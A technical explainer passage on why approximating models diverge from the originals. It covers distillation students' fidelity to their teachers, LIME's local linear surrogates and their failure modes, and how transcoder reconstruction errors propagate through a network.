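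Another possible explanation was that students are distilled on the teacher's own training images, on which the teacher is unusually confident. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on either half or both. Students distilled on only the unused half matched their teacher more closely than those distilled on only the teacher's half, but were less accurate. The highest agreement was only about 85%.

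### Does the student match the teacher on its own training data?

The remaining possible cause was optimisation, which can be tested by measuring agreement on the training inputs. With crops and flips alone, ResNet-56 students agreed with their teachers almost perfectly on these inputs. When 50,000 synthetic images were added, agreement on the training data fell to 95%. With rotations, vertical flips or colour changes, it was between 80% and 90%, and with all three combined, it fell to 60% in self-distillation.

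Yet the combined changes led to better test agreement than several milder ones. Stanton and colleagues describe this trade-off. A student trained on few inputs can fit them all and still be wrong elsewhere. Extra inputs provide more information about the teacher but make it harder to fit, and a student trained on many inputs fails to fit them.

To study the failure more closely, they switched to ResNet-20, a smaller network that could not match its teacher on the training data even with crops and flips. They also replaced batch normalisation, because the running statistics it stores can make two networks with identical weights give different outputs. Training agreement was 78.95% after 300 epochs (passes through the data) and 83.3% after 5,000. The longer runs also dropped weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so some of the improvement may not come from the extra training. Adam, another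 popular optimiser, did worse than plain stochastic gradient descent.

What did work was starting near the answer. They set the student's initial weights to:

θ_s = λ θ_t + (1 − λ) θ_r

Here θ_t are the trained teacher's weights and θ_r are random ones. For λ up to 0.25, students ended in a distinct, worse region of the loss surface. At λ = 0.375 they reached the teacher's region and nearly 100% agreement. Students that started from the teacher's weights before its training reached 77.1% test agreement, no better than the 77.2% from a random start.

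### How much of the agreement is copying?

Even 86% agreement overstates how much the student learned from this particular teacher. As a control in their augmentation experiments, Stanton and colleagues compared the teacher with students of a different teacher. Those students often agreed with it nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the teacher and student both being good at the task.

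*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compares distilled students with students trained without a teacher and students distilled from a random teacher, using small GPT-style language models trained on Shakespeare. The distilled students agreed with their teacher more than the best control did, mostly on tokens that the teacher predicted wrongly. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers.

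### What happens with far more data?

CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, which may have been too few for Stanton and colleagues to rule out estimation error. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* addresses this by using about six million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten classes. Students were trained on up to 20 times as many images as their teachers.

As the student's training set grew, its agreement with the teacher on training images and its agreement on test images converged. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√κ, where κ is the student's number of training images divided by the teacher's, so quadrupling the student's data roughly halved the difference. But both converged to a value below 100%, even when the teacher was smaller than the student.

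The difference shrinks in the way we would expect of estimation error. In self-distillation the class limit is zero, so any difference that remains with unlimited data should be mostly optimisation error. However, according to the paper, its training settings were not tuned and suited the small networks especially badly. The plateau may therefore be lower than a well-tuned optimiser would reach.

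The paper also applies the bias–variance split to students' error against the true label probabilities, to explain when distillation improves accuracy. With little data, most of the error is variance, which the teacher's soft probabilities reduce. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61% with a tenth of the training images, but added only 2 points with all of them. When data is plentiful, the teacher's mistakes remain as bias, and training on true labels eventually does better.

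This split concerns task risk, but it also works for fidelity if the teacher's probabilities replace the true ones. Anyone who can train many students can estimate both parts. The bias would still combine the class limit with any optimisation failure that all the students share, so estimating it would not separate the two.

### A bound with four terms

A more ambitious theoretical split comes from Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*. A model's generalisation gap is its expected error on new data minus its error on its training data. Their main result is:

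student's generalisation gap ≤ teacher's generalisation gap + σ√(2K)

K is the KL divergence between two random processes, one that produces the student and its teacher-labelled data, and one that produces the teacher and its real data. σ measures how much the teacher's generalisation gap varies between training runs.

K is abstract, so Li and He work it out for a simple case. The truth is a matrix W* that turns d inputs into k outputs, with noise of variance ν². The teacher is a random matrix W_T with average W̄ and covariance Σ_T, and the student is a version of W_T with fewer independent directions. X holds the n training inputs, λ is the strength of the pull towards zero in the teacher's training, and β is the weight on fitting the data. K is then at most the average of the sum of four terms:

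- Teacher prediction error: (‖(W̄ − W*)X‖² + k tr(XᵀΣ_T X)) / 2ν². This is the teacher's bias and variance on the training inputs.
- Student capacity: λ‖W_T(I − M)‖² + (β/ν²)‖W_T(I − M)X‖², where M is the projection that loses least. This is what the student's restricted form throws away.
- Geometry mismatch: (k/2)(tr(Σ_T⁻¹Σ_S) − d + log(det Σ_T / det Σ_S)), where Σ_S is the covariance of the student's weights. It is zero when the two covariances are equal.
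- Posterior spread: k(λ tr(Σ_T) + (β/ν²) tr(XᵀΣ_T X)). Li and He describe it as the contribution of random variation in the teacher's weights.

The last term, the posterior spread, is always kd, the number of weights in the teacher, whatever the data or the quality of the distillation. This is because Σ_T⁻¹ = λI + (β/ν²)XXᵀ in this model, so the bracket equals tr(Σ_T Σ_T⁻¹), which is d. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Li and He's formula makes σ at least 1/(2√n), so this term alone adds at least √(kd/2n) to the bound. For a teacher with ten weights per training example, that is about 2.2, although the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1.

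On a real network, only the first term has an obvious substitute, which is the teacher's error on test data. Student capacity, like the class limit, cannot be computed. Computing the geometry mismatch requires the distribution of weights over many training runs, and the two models' weights must correspond. K is infinite if the student's training can produce models that the teacher's training never would. Li and He leave experiments to future work.

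The bound also does not address Stanton and colleagues' question. It limits the generalisation gap, not disagreement with the teacher, and it has no term for failed optimisation because the example assumes that the student is centred on the best low-rank approximation. Its terms only add, so it cannot show errors that cancel. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) instead gives an exact identity with a cross-term like the one for task risk, which allows for students that outperform misspecified teachers.

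### Is optimisation still the main cause in language models?

Recent work on language models supports the idea that a student's starting point matters. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) compresses a 49-billion-parameter model by rounding each weight to 4 bits. The rounded model is the student, so it starts very close to its teacher. After distillation on about 0.3 billion tokens, its KL divergence from the teacher on held-out text was 0.004. When the same rounded model was trained on labels instead, the divergence was 0.311, although its cross-entropy equalled the teacher's. Starting close to the teacher was therefore not enough to match it closely without a loss that rewards copying. The experiment did not include a 4-bit student with random initial weights, so it does not show how much the starting point contributed.

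In a second experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and code, Xin and colleagues distilled on code alone. The student scored 71.0% on a mathematics competition, compared with 71.7% when distilled on both mathematics and code, and 73.0% for the teacher. This suggests that a student which starts near its teacher needs less variety in its data. But rounding had lowered the score by only 3.6 points, so distillation had little to recover.

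Sometimes the obstacle is a restriction on how training can change the student's weights, rather than the student's size or the optimiser. *Train What You Deploy* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) examines Low-Rank Clone, a method that builds a small language model by projecting a large one's weights. The student's MLP layers contain full-width matrices, but training can change them only within a subspace inherited from the teacher, which leaves between 62.5% and 81.4% of their degrees of freedom out of reach.

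Training the whole matrices from the same starting point raised the average score on nine benchmarks by about 2 to 3 points with two Llama teachers and by 6.4 with a Qwen teacher. Neither adding the same number of trainable parameters inside the old subspace nor training on five times as much text raised the score. The class limit thus depends on which models training can reach, and these may be far fewer than the student's size suggests. Each result comes from a single training run, and benchmark scores do not show whether the students also matched their teachers more closely.

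In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found something like the trade-off between coverage and difficulty in students trained from random weights. They altered the input text during the first part of training, for example by adding the vectors of random tokens to each token's vector, and had the teacher predict from the altered text. Moderate changes lowered the student's loss on ordinary text by up to 0.025, more than the 0.017 improvement from distillation over training on labels. Large changes made the student worse than ordinary distillation did.

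But the explanation seems to differ from the one for images. When only the teacher received the noise and the student received clean text, about 90% of the benefit remained, so the student did not need new inputs. Cai and colleagues also measured how each model's predictions changed under a small step in the direction of the noise. The students' responses were almost uncorrelated with the teacher's, so the students had become better language models without learning how the teacher's predictions change near its inputs.

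None of these experiments repeats the decisive measurement, which is how closely a randomly initialised student with the teacher's architecture agrees with the teacher on the training data. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* measures agreement for language models, but its students trained only small add-on matrices, so either the restricted model class or poor optimisation could explain why they don't match their teachers. It is also unclear which outputs to compare. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares complete responses because next-token agreement measures fidelity only locally. A student that continues its own text can drift into contexts it never trained on, a problem that on-policy distillation tries to fix. It is therefore still unclear whether optimisation is the main cause for large language models.

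### What elimination can establish

Stanton and colleagues' strongest result is that a self-distilled student still disagreed with its teacher on 17% of the training inputs after 5,000 epochs. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could match the teacher on every input by using the same weights. The disagreement therefore shows that training failed to minimise the student's loss, and a lack of capacity or data isn't needed to explain it.

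Optimisation may not cause most of the gap on new inputs. The ResNet-56 students trained with ordinary crops and flips agreed with their teachers on almost all the training images, but in self-distillation they agreed on fewer than 80% of test images. For these students, the data seems to be the bigger problem. This is uncertain, because the teachers classify nearly all training images correctly, so a student can agree with them there by learning the right answers. The KL divergence on the training images would be more informative than agreement.

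Testing one cause at a time also fails when two causes have to be fixed together. Suppose a student has 77% test agreement, and that better data or a better optimiser alone would raise it to 78%, but both together would raise it to 99%. A researcher who tested each fix separately would wrongly dismiss both causes. This is plausible given the trade-off between coverage and difficulty, since varied data is of little use to a student that cannot fit it. Training four students, with neither fix, each fix alone, and both fixes, would reveal the interaction.

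Elimination also cannot identify a cause that is not on the list. Someone who checked the size of a Low-Rank Clone student and then trained it for longer would have ruled out both capacity and training time, but missed the restriction on what training could change.

Starting the student close to the teacher's weights was the only intervention that produced near-perfect agreement. This has no practical use in self-distillation, because anyone who has those weights can copy them. It is useful when the student is a compressed version of the teacher and can inherit its weights, as in 4-bit rounding. A student with a different architecture usually has no such starting point, and there is not yet a reliable way to fix the poor optimisation blamed for its mismatch with the teacher.

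## What goes wrong when LIME fits a line around one prediction?

The gap between LIME's linear model and the model it explains comes from choices made before the fit: how to describe the input, which variants of it to try, and how much each variant counts. LIME mostly avoids the training difficulties that can make a distilled student fail, because a formula gives the best weights for the small linear model it fits in its last step.

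### The five steps

To explain the original's output f(x) on an input x, Ribeiro and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Describe x in a form people can read, as a list with one entry per word of a text or per patch of an image. A 1 means that the word or patch is present and a 0 that it is missing.
2. Create many variants. For each one, choose at random how many entries to keep, and then which.
3. Turn each variant's list z′ back into a real input z, by deleting words or greying out patches, and run the original on it to get f(z).
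4. Weight each variant by its closeness to x, with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model g that uses at most K entries, by minimising the weighted squared error:

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Finding the best K entries is intractable, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a regression method that pushes many coefficients to zero, and then computes their weights by least squares. Each choice has its own way of going wrong, and most correspond to a term of the basic identity:

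| Choice | What can go wrong | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Readable description | Inputs that the original treats differently get the same description | Class limit |
| Sampling distribution | The variants are unlike the inputs that matter | Distribution mismatch |
| Kernel width | Too wide, and distant variants dominate; too narrow, and few variants count | Distribution mismatch or estimation error |
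| Straight line | The original bends, or its inputs interact | Class limit |
| Finite sample | The coefficients change from run to run | Estimation error |
| Lasso selection | A better set of K entries exists | Optimisation error |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's surrogates are limited both by the features they use and by being linear. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent image patches can explain why. If the original model is highly non-linear even close to the input x, there may be no line that fits it faithfully there.

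Distribution mismatch is harder to identify, because LIME's users rarely state a deployment distribution. They want to know how the original model behaves "near" x, but "near" could mean many things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls locality a modelling assumption about which perturbations should stand in for nearby counterfactuals. Two people who choose different kernel widths may therefore get different explanations without either making a mistake.

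A review consisting of the words "not good" is enough to show this. Suppose that a classifier gives the following probabilities that the review is positive:

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.1 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the best linear model is 0.65 − 0.5 × "not" + 0.1 × "good", with an R² of 0.74. But "good" has the wrong sign for this review, since deleting it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3. No linear model fits all four values, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present. The kernel width determines how the error is spread across the variants. If each deletion halves a variant's weight, the coefficient of "good" is exactly zero. As the kernel narrows further, the coefficient approaches −0.2, the word's true effect in this review. LIME can present "good" as positive, irrelevant or negative depending on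 the kernel width, which most users never change.

### A linear original that LIME gets wrong

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that these problems persist even when the original is linear. They studied the version of LIME for tables, which by default divides each variable into four bins. Its readable description records only whether a variant falls in the same bin as x.

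For an original f(x) = a·x + b and samples from a normal distribution, the coefficient of variable j settles, as the sample grows, at:

βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of samples in the same bin as x. θⱼ is αⱼ times the difference between the variable's overall weighted mean and its mean inside the bin. Substituting one into the other gives a simpler form:

βⱼ = aⱼ × (mean of variable j inside the bin − its mean outside the bin)

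Both means weight the samples by closeness. The coefficient is proportional to the true slope aⱼ, so LIME correctly gives zero to a variable that the original model ignores. But the factor in brackets differs between variables. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 20 times on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with ten variables and 10,000 samples per run. The two variables that matter have equally strong effects, but their coefficients were near 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second variable disappeared from the explanation.

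An example with one variable shows why. Let f(x) = x, let the samples follow a standard normal distribution, and let the input be 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674. With the kernel written as exp(−D²/2ν²) and a width ν of 0.69, the weighted mean of x is 0.337 both inside and outside the bin. The coefficient is therefore zero, and the surrogate outputs 0.337 everywhere. This explanation implies that the output does not depend on x, even though x is the only variable in f.

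At the input x, the surrogate's output is a weighted average of the original model's outputs over samples in the same bins as x. This average equals f(x) only if x lies at the average position within its bins or the errors of several variables cancel. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that the local error is in general bounded away from zero, and 100 repeated runs agreed with the value they predicted. With more samples, the random scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the coefficients still converge to the wrong values.

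The error comes from the binning, because the original model is linear and least squares on the variables themselves would recover a·x + b exactly from any sufficiently varied sample, whatever the weights. The bins turn the surrogate into a step function, and the sampling distribution and kernel determine how badly the steps fit. This error falls under class limit in the basic identity, but the remedy is to turn off the binning rather than fit a more flexible curve. The theorem assumes a linear original, no penalty on the coefficients, and distances between the variables' actual values. LIME's standard code measures distance on the binned description, though Garreau and von Luxburg expect it to behave similarly.

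### Less faithful nearby than further away

LIME's version for tabular data draws its samples from the whole range of the data, regardless of where x is, and relies on the kernel to make the fit local. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested whether that works. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons, one per class. To score a LIME surrogate, they drew new points uniformly from a ball around x and compared the surrogate's classifications with the forest's.

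LIME's surrogates had lower fidelity to the forest in small balls around the three points examined than in large ones, although a local explanation is meant to be accurate close to its point. LIME had picked up the overall shape of the forest's boundary, so the three surrogates had similar slopes even though the boundary ran in different directions near each point.

Their repair, called Local Surrogate, changes the sampling. It searches outwards from x for the nearest point that the forest puts in the other class, then samples uniformly around that point. They compared it with standard LIME and with LIME using a narrower kernel tuned to each dataset. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

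| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The narrower kernel was nearly as good on the half-moons, which have two variables, but made little difference elsewhere. A likely reason is that a kernel can only reweight samples LIME has already drawn, and few of these are close to x when there are many variables. However, Local Surrogate describes the nearest boundary, which may be some way from x and may depend on different variables than the original model's output at x does.

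Gaudel and colleagues found that reducing the kernel width from the default of 0.75 to 0.1 on a wine dataset set every coefficient to zero, because almost all the weight fell on x itself. Their method, s-LIME, draws samples at a distance of about σ from x and weights them equally. For images, it fades patches partly to black instead of removing them. If the original model is smooth, s-LIME's coefficients approach the model's gradient at x (its slope in each direction) as σ shrinks.

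On data from COMPAS, an American score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, the best average R² for a small neural network rose from 0.31 with LIME to 0.79 with s-LIME. For AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Smaller neighbourhoods may account for part of the increase, because any smooth function is nearly straight within them. A better test is whether the explanation identifies the variables that the original model uses. For a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, LIME identified 52% of them and s-LIME 100%.

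For a decision tree on the same data, the two methods found 65% and 66%. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which variables matter. Better sampling does not help when a line fits poorly at every useful scale. s-LIME also cannot explain text classifiers, because words cannot be partly deleted.

### Same input, different explanations

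LIME's samples are random, so two runs on the same input can select different features. Even a large sample can contain little information about small changes. If LIME makes 5,000 variants of a 50-word text by removing a uniformly random number of words, only about 100 variants lack exactly one word, or about two for each word in the text, while about half lack 25 words or more.

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) list three sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations: random sampling, the choice of settings, and differences between the inputs being explained. To examine the first two, they generated data with eight variables from a known decision tree. The first three variables sort each case into one of six leaves, and the label within each leaf depends on a different set of three variables. They trained a random forest on the data, took one point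 from each leaf, and ran LIME 100 times on each point, recording the three variables it selected each time.

LIME's selections varied between runs, but it mostly chose the variables that sort cases into leaves, even where other variables determined the label. On one leaf, LIME chose the right three variables when it sampled ten times closer to the point. So the forest had learned the local rule there, and LIME had missed it by sampling too widely. On the other leaves, the forest itself may have learned the rule badly, in which case the error did not come from LIME.

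Their third source is not really an error in LIME. They trained a classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME consistently picked the informative words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", but for another it picked mostly uninformative words. Classifiers do sometimes rely on irrelevant words, and a faithful explanation should then list them.

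Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 50 times on each of two people in the COMPAS data. They judged the explanations trustworthy because the runs selected the same five variables, including race and age. Agreement between runs rules out only a large estimation error. Runs can still agree on a wrong answer, as they would for f(x) = x, where LIME with enough samples would return zero every time although the slope is 1. Zhang and colleagues also had no access to COMPAS, so they explained a random forest that imitated its scores. Any conclusion about COMPAS therefore depends on two surrogates, the forest and LIME's linear model, and repeating LIME tests only the second.

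*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that LIME's ranking of features can change with the random noise and the number of samples, and that people often overlook this.

### Good on average, worse for some groups

Average fidelity can hide large differences between people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured these differences on four datasets covering income (48,842 people), bar exam results (20,427), deaths in intensive care (21,139) and reoffending (6,150). They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on half of each dataset and kept a tenth for testing. They defined fidelity as the share of test cases in which a person's LIME surrogate classified that person the same way as the original model.

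Overall fidelity exceeded 85% in every case, but the group with the least faithful explanations fell 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points below the average. The largest shortfall was for one of five racial groups in the bar exam data, when the neural network was the original model. In the income data, the network's explanations were 20.6 points less faithful for one sex than for the other. The sex with the less faithful explanations was only 6.9 points below the average, so it must have been the majority, at about two thirds of the people.

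Such gaps can mislead anyone who uses a surrogate to check the original for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the disparity between two groups in the surrogate's average output equals the disparity in the original's, plus the difference between the surrogate's average errors on the two groups. Suppose the original approves 60% of men and 60% of women. If the surrogate is right on average for men but 5 points too low for women, it shows a 5-point disparity that the original does not have. Errors that favor the disadvantaged group could hide a real disparity.

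They also tested SHAP, a related method based on Shapley values, and found no gaps when it used every variable. SHAP's explanation then adds up to the original model's output at x by construction, so this score is always perfect. An exact match at x does not show that the surrogate is accurate at any nearby point.

A gap between groups shows which groups get worse explanations, but finding out why takes further experiments. The likely causes include LIME's use of a straight line and its limit on the number of variables. Gaps were usually smaller when the original model was a logistic regression, and they grew when the surrogate could use fewer variables. Refitting each surrogate with extra weight on the samples it had misclassified narrowed the gaps for the neural network on three datasets but not on the reoffending data.

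### Why a high local R² is weak evidence

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* treats a high R² on LIME's own perturbed samples as a sign that the coefficients represent the original model's local behaviour well. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also measures fidelity on generated perturbations. This score reflects the class limit and, if the test samples are new, the estimation error. It cannot detect distribution mismatch, because the surrogate is tested on the same distribution it was fitted to.

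In the parabola example from the basic identity, the line x − 1/6, fitted to x² on [0,1], has an R² of 0.94 on that interval. On [1,2] its R² is −0.77, so it does worse than always predicting the mean of x² on that interval.

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, checked whether LIME's samples resemble real inputs. For each of 717 test posts about atheism or Christianity, they compared LIME's variants of the post with the most similar real posts, using a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. With 20 or more samples, the test rejected a shared distribution for all 717 posts. The original model's outputs on the two sets also differed for 72% of the posts at 20 samples and for all but one at 100.

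The test detects a difference but does not measure how much harm that difference does. Some of LIME's variants may also be closer to the post being explained than any real post is. Still, the classifier will not normally receive a post with half its words missing, and a line that predicts its output on such posts may mispredict its output on the posts it does receive.

Gaudel and colleagues found that the kernel width with the highest R² was also the best for recovering the features that the original model used. This is some evidence that R² is a reasonable guide for tuning LIME, but a high R² does not show that any particular explanation holds for real inputs.

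### Surrogates for language models

Deleting words is especially damaging to text, so some recent methods change how LIME creates its variants. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model replace the deleted words with fluent alternatives, and found the explanations more stable and plausible than those from random deletion. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to delete whole sentences. This keeps the grammar intact, but the explanation can no longer single out individual words.

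In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the linear form itself limits how faithful a surrogate can be. They masked random parts of inputs to language models and to an image-captioning model, then fitted two surrogates to the outputs: a sparse linear model and a set of decision trees, which can represent interactions such as the one between "not" and "good". As they added masks, the linear model stopped improving while the trees continued to improve. If estimation error had been the obstacle, more data would have helped the linear model, so the plateau points to a limit of the linear class. On average, the trees reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than the linear model.

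That figure is an R² on 1,000 new masks per input. *SPEX* (2025), which introduced the method that ProxySPEX speeds up, uses 10,000. Because the masks are uniformly random, nearly all of them remove between 40% and 60% of a 300-word review. The scores therefore measure how well the surrogate predicts the model's response to heavily damaged text, and may be a poor guide to how well it predicts the effect of changing one word.

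Another approach is to explain an expensive language model by running LIME on a small, cheap one. Explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 inputs with 1,000 variants each takes 50,000 queries, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, 2025) price at over $100. They first test on a sample whether the small model's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations made directly from the large model, then use the small model only on inputs where both models give the same answer. This cut the cost by up to 88%, and Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached over 90% fidelity for GPT-4o on six datasets.

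The 90% is relative to how well a LIME surrogate fitted to GPT-4o itself predicts its answers. If that surrogate predicted 80% of the answers on altered prompts, a proxy explanation at 90% of that level would predict 72%. The figure also covers only the inputs on which the two models agree. The proxy explanations were still useful for finding deliberately harmful examples in GPT-4o's prompts. When Liu and colleagues used the small model's explanations to choose which examples to remove, GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying sentiment recovered to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using its own explanations and 87.1% when they deleted examples at random.

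In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models the same yes-or-no reading questions, deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far each model's confidence moved. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the confidence itself, 0.45 for the effects of deleting a sentence and 0.17 for the effects of deleting a single word. Repeated measurements of the sentence effects had a squared correlation of at least 0.91, so noise does not explain the disagreement.

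Much of the agreement on confidence came from both models distinguishing "yes" questions from "no" questions. Among questions with the same correct answer, the confidence figures fell to between 0.41 and 0.50, close to those for deletions.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Liu and colleagues score whether an explanation predicts the model's answers, and two models can give the same answers while relying on different sentences. There is also some support for their rule of using the small model only where both models agree, since the squared correlation for deletions rose to between 0.51 and 0.56 on questions that both answered correctly.

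How well a proxy works also depends on the question. Chlenski and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to find the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of questions where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the other two thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

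## What do a transcoder's reconstruction errors do to the whole model?

A transcoder approximates one layer inside a network, and the layers after it can shrink or enlarge its errors before they reach the output. When transcoders replace many layers at once, the later ones also receive inputs that the earlier ones have altered. The model's output may therefore still differ greatly from the original's even if each transcoder fits its own layer well.

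### What training rewards

Dunefsky and colleagues train a transcoder to minimise, on each token:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the feature activations zᵢ, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty also lowers the activations of the features that stay active. Suppose a single feature, with an output vector of length 1, would reproduce the layer's output exactly at an activation of 1. The loss is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation settles at 0.9 and the transcoder's output is 10% too small. Longer training does not remove this error, because it comes from the loss.

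The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues covers all the MLP layers together. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, with residual stream x_ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The training loss adds up over all layers:

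loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖w_ℓ,i‖ a_ℓ,i)

Here y_ℓ is the true MLP output, w_ℓ,i is all of feature i's output vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is close to a count of the active features and does little to shrink strongly active ones.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and its normalised error is about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on average, and its error is 21.7%.

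What Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model uses a transcoder's outputs in place of every MLP layer's outputs and keeps the original attention layers. Neither training loss measures how far this model's final output is from the original's.

### Equal errors, unequal effects

A transcoder's reconstruction error can grow as it passes through later layers. For example, suppose a model has two MLP layers and a residual stream of one number, with input x. The first layer adds x to the stream, giving a total h, and the second adds h². For x = 1, h is 2 and the output is 2 + 4 = 6. If a transcoder that adds 0.9x replaces the first layer, h falls to 1.9 and the output to 1.9 + 3.61 = 5.51. The error is 0.1 after the first layer and 0.49 in the model's output.

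In a real model the stream is a long list of numbers, so an error has a direction as well as a size. A small error e changes the output by approximately J e, where J is the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to those numbers. Training reduces the length of e, but the size of the change in the output depends on the length of J e. If J multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, the errors (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) have the same training loss, but the first changes the output by 3 and the second by 0.03.

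In March 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 small suggested that sparse autoencoders make errors in unusually harmful directions. It replaced the residual stream at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after, then repeated this with a random point as far from the true activation as the reconstruction was. Across 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

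Even when only one token was altered, the reconstruction caused more than twice as much divergence as a random point. The difference therefore can't come only from the autoencoder making similar errors on neighbouring tokens, which would add up while random errors tend to cancel. Shrinkage, the undershoot that the sparsity penalty produces, did not account for the difference either. The ratio also varied a great deal between tokens, with many reconstructions doing about as much damage as a typical random point and others doing far more.

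The random points themselves were a large part of the explanation. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, whereas the random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If later layers responded to only 50 of them, those 50 would contain on average 50/768, or 6.5%, of a random error's squared length, compared with 100% for an error confined to them.

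Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with a fairer comparison. They generated random activations with the same covariance as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. These errors did much more damage than the evenly spread ones, and on average about as much as the autoencoder's. The damage was nearly equal at layer 6 but differed more at some other layers, and this variation remains unexplained.

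*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found similar evidence by gradually moving one activation towards either a second real activation or the autoencoder's reconstruction of that second activation. The two had almost identical effects on the model, though the reconstructions took effect slightly later.

The fairer comparison shows that the reconstruction errors resemble ordinary variation in the activations, to which later layers respond strongly. The reconstructions are still just as damaging. Reducing the squared error should still help, but some of the reduction may be in directions that hardly affect the output.

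End-to-end sparse autoencoders are trained to match the model's final probabilities instead of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim note that these autoencoders' reconstructions generally have a large squared error but a low KL divergence, which is only possible if much of the error lies in directions that have little effect on later layers. All of these experiments are on autoencoders in one small model. A transcoder replaces only one layer's contribution to the residual stream, so its errors may do less damage than errors in reconstructing the whole stream.

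### Replacing many layers at once

To see how the errors of several transcoders combine, let F₀ be the original model's output on some input, and F_k its output once transcoders have replaced the first k of L MLP layers. Then:

F_L − F₀ = (F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (F_L − F_{L−1})

This is a telescoping sum, like the basic identity, so it always holds. But each term depends on the replacements already made.

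In the two-layer example, suppose the second layer's transcoder adds 2h instead of h². On the original model's activation, h = 2, it is exactly right, since both give 4. Replacing only the second layer therefore changes nothing. But once a transcoder has replaced the first layer, h is 1.9, and the second transcoder adds 3.8 where the original layer would add 3.61. The output is then 5.7:

| Order of replacement | Change from layer 1 | Change from layer 2 | Total |
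|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 first | −0.49 | +0.19 | −0.30 |
| Layer 2 first | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

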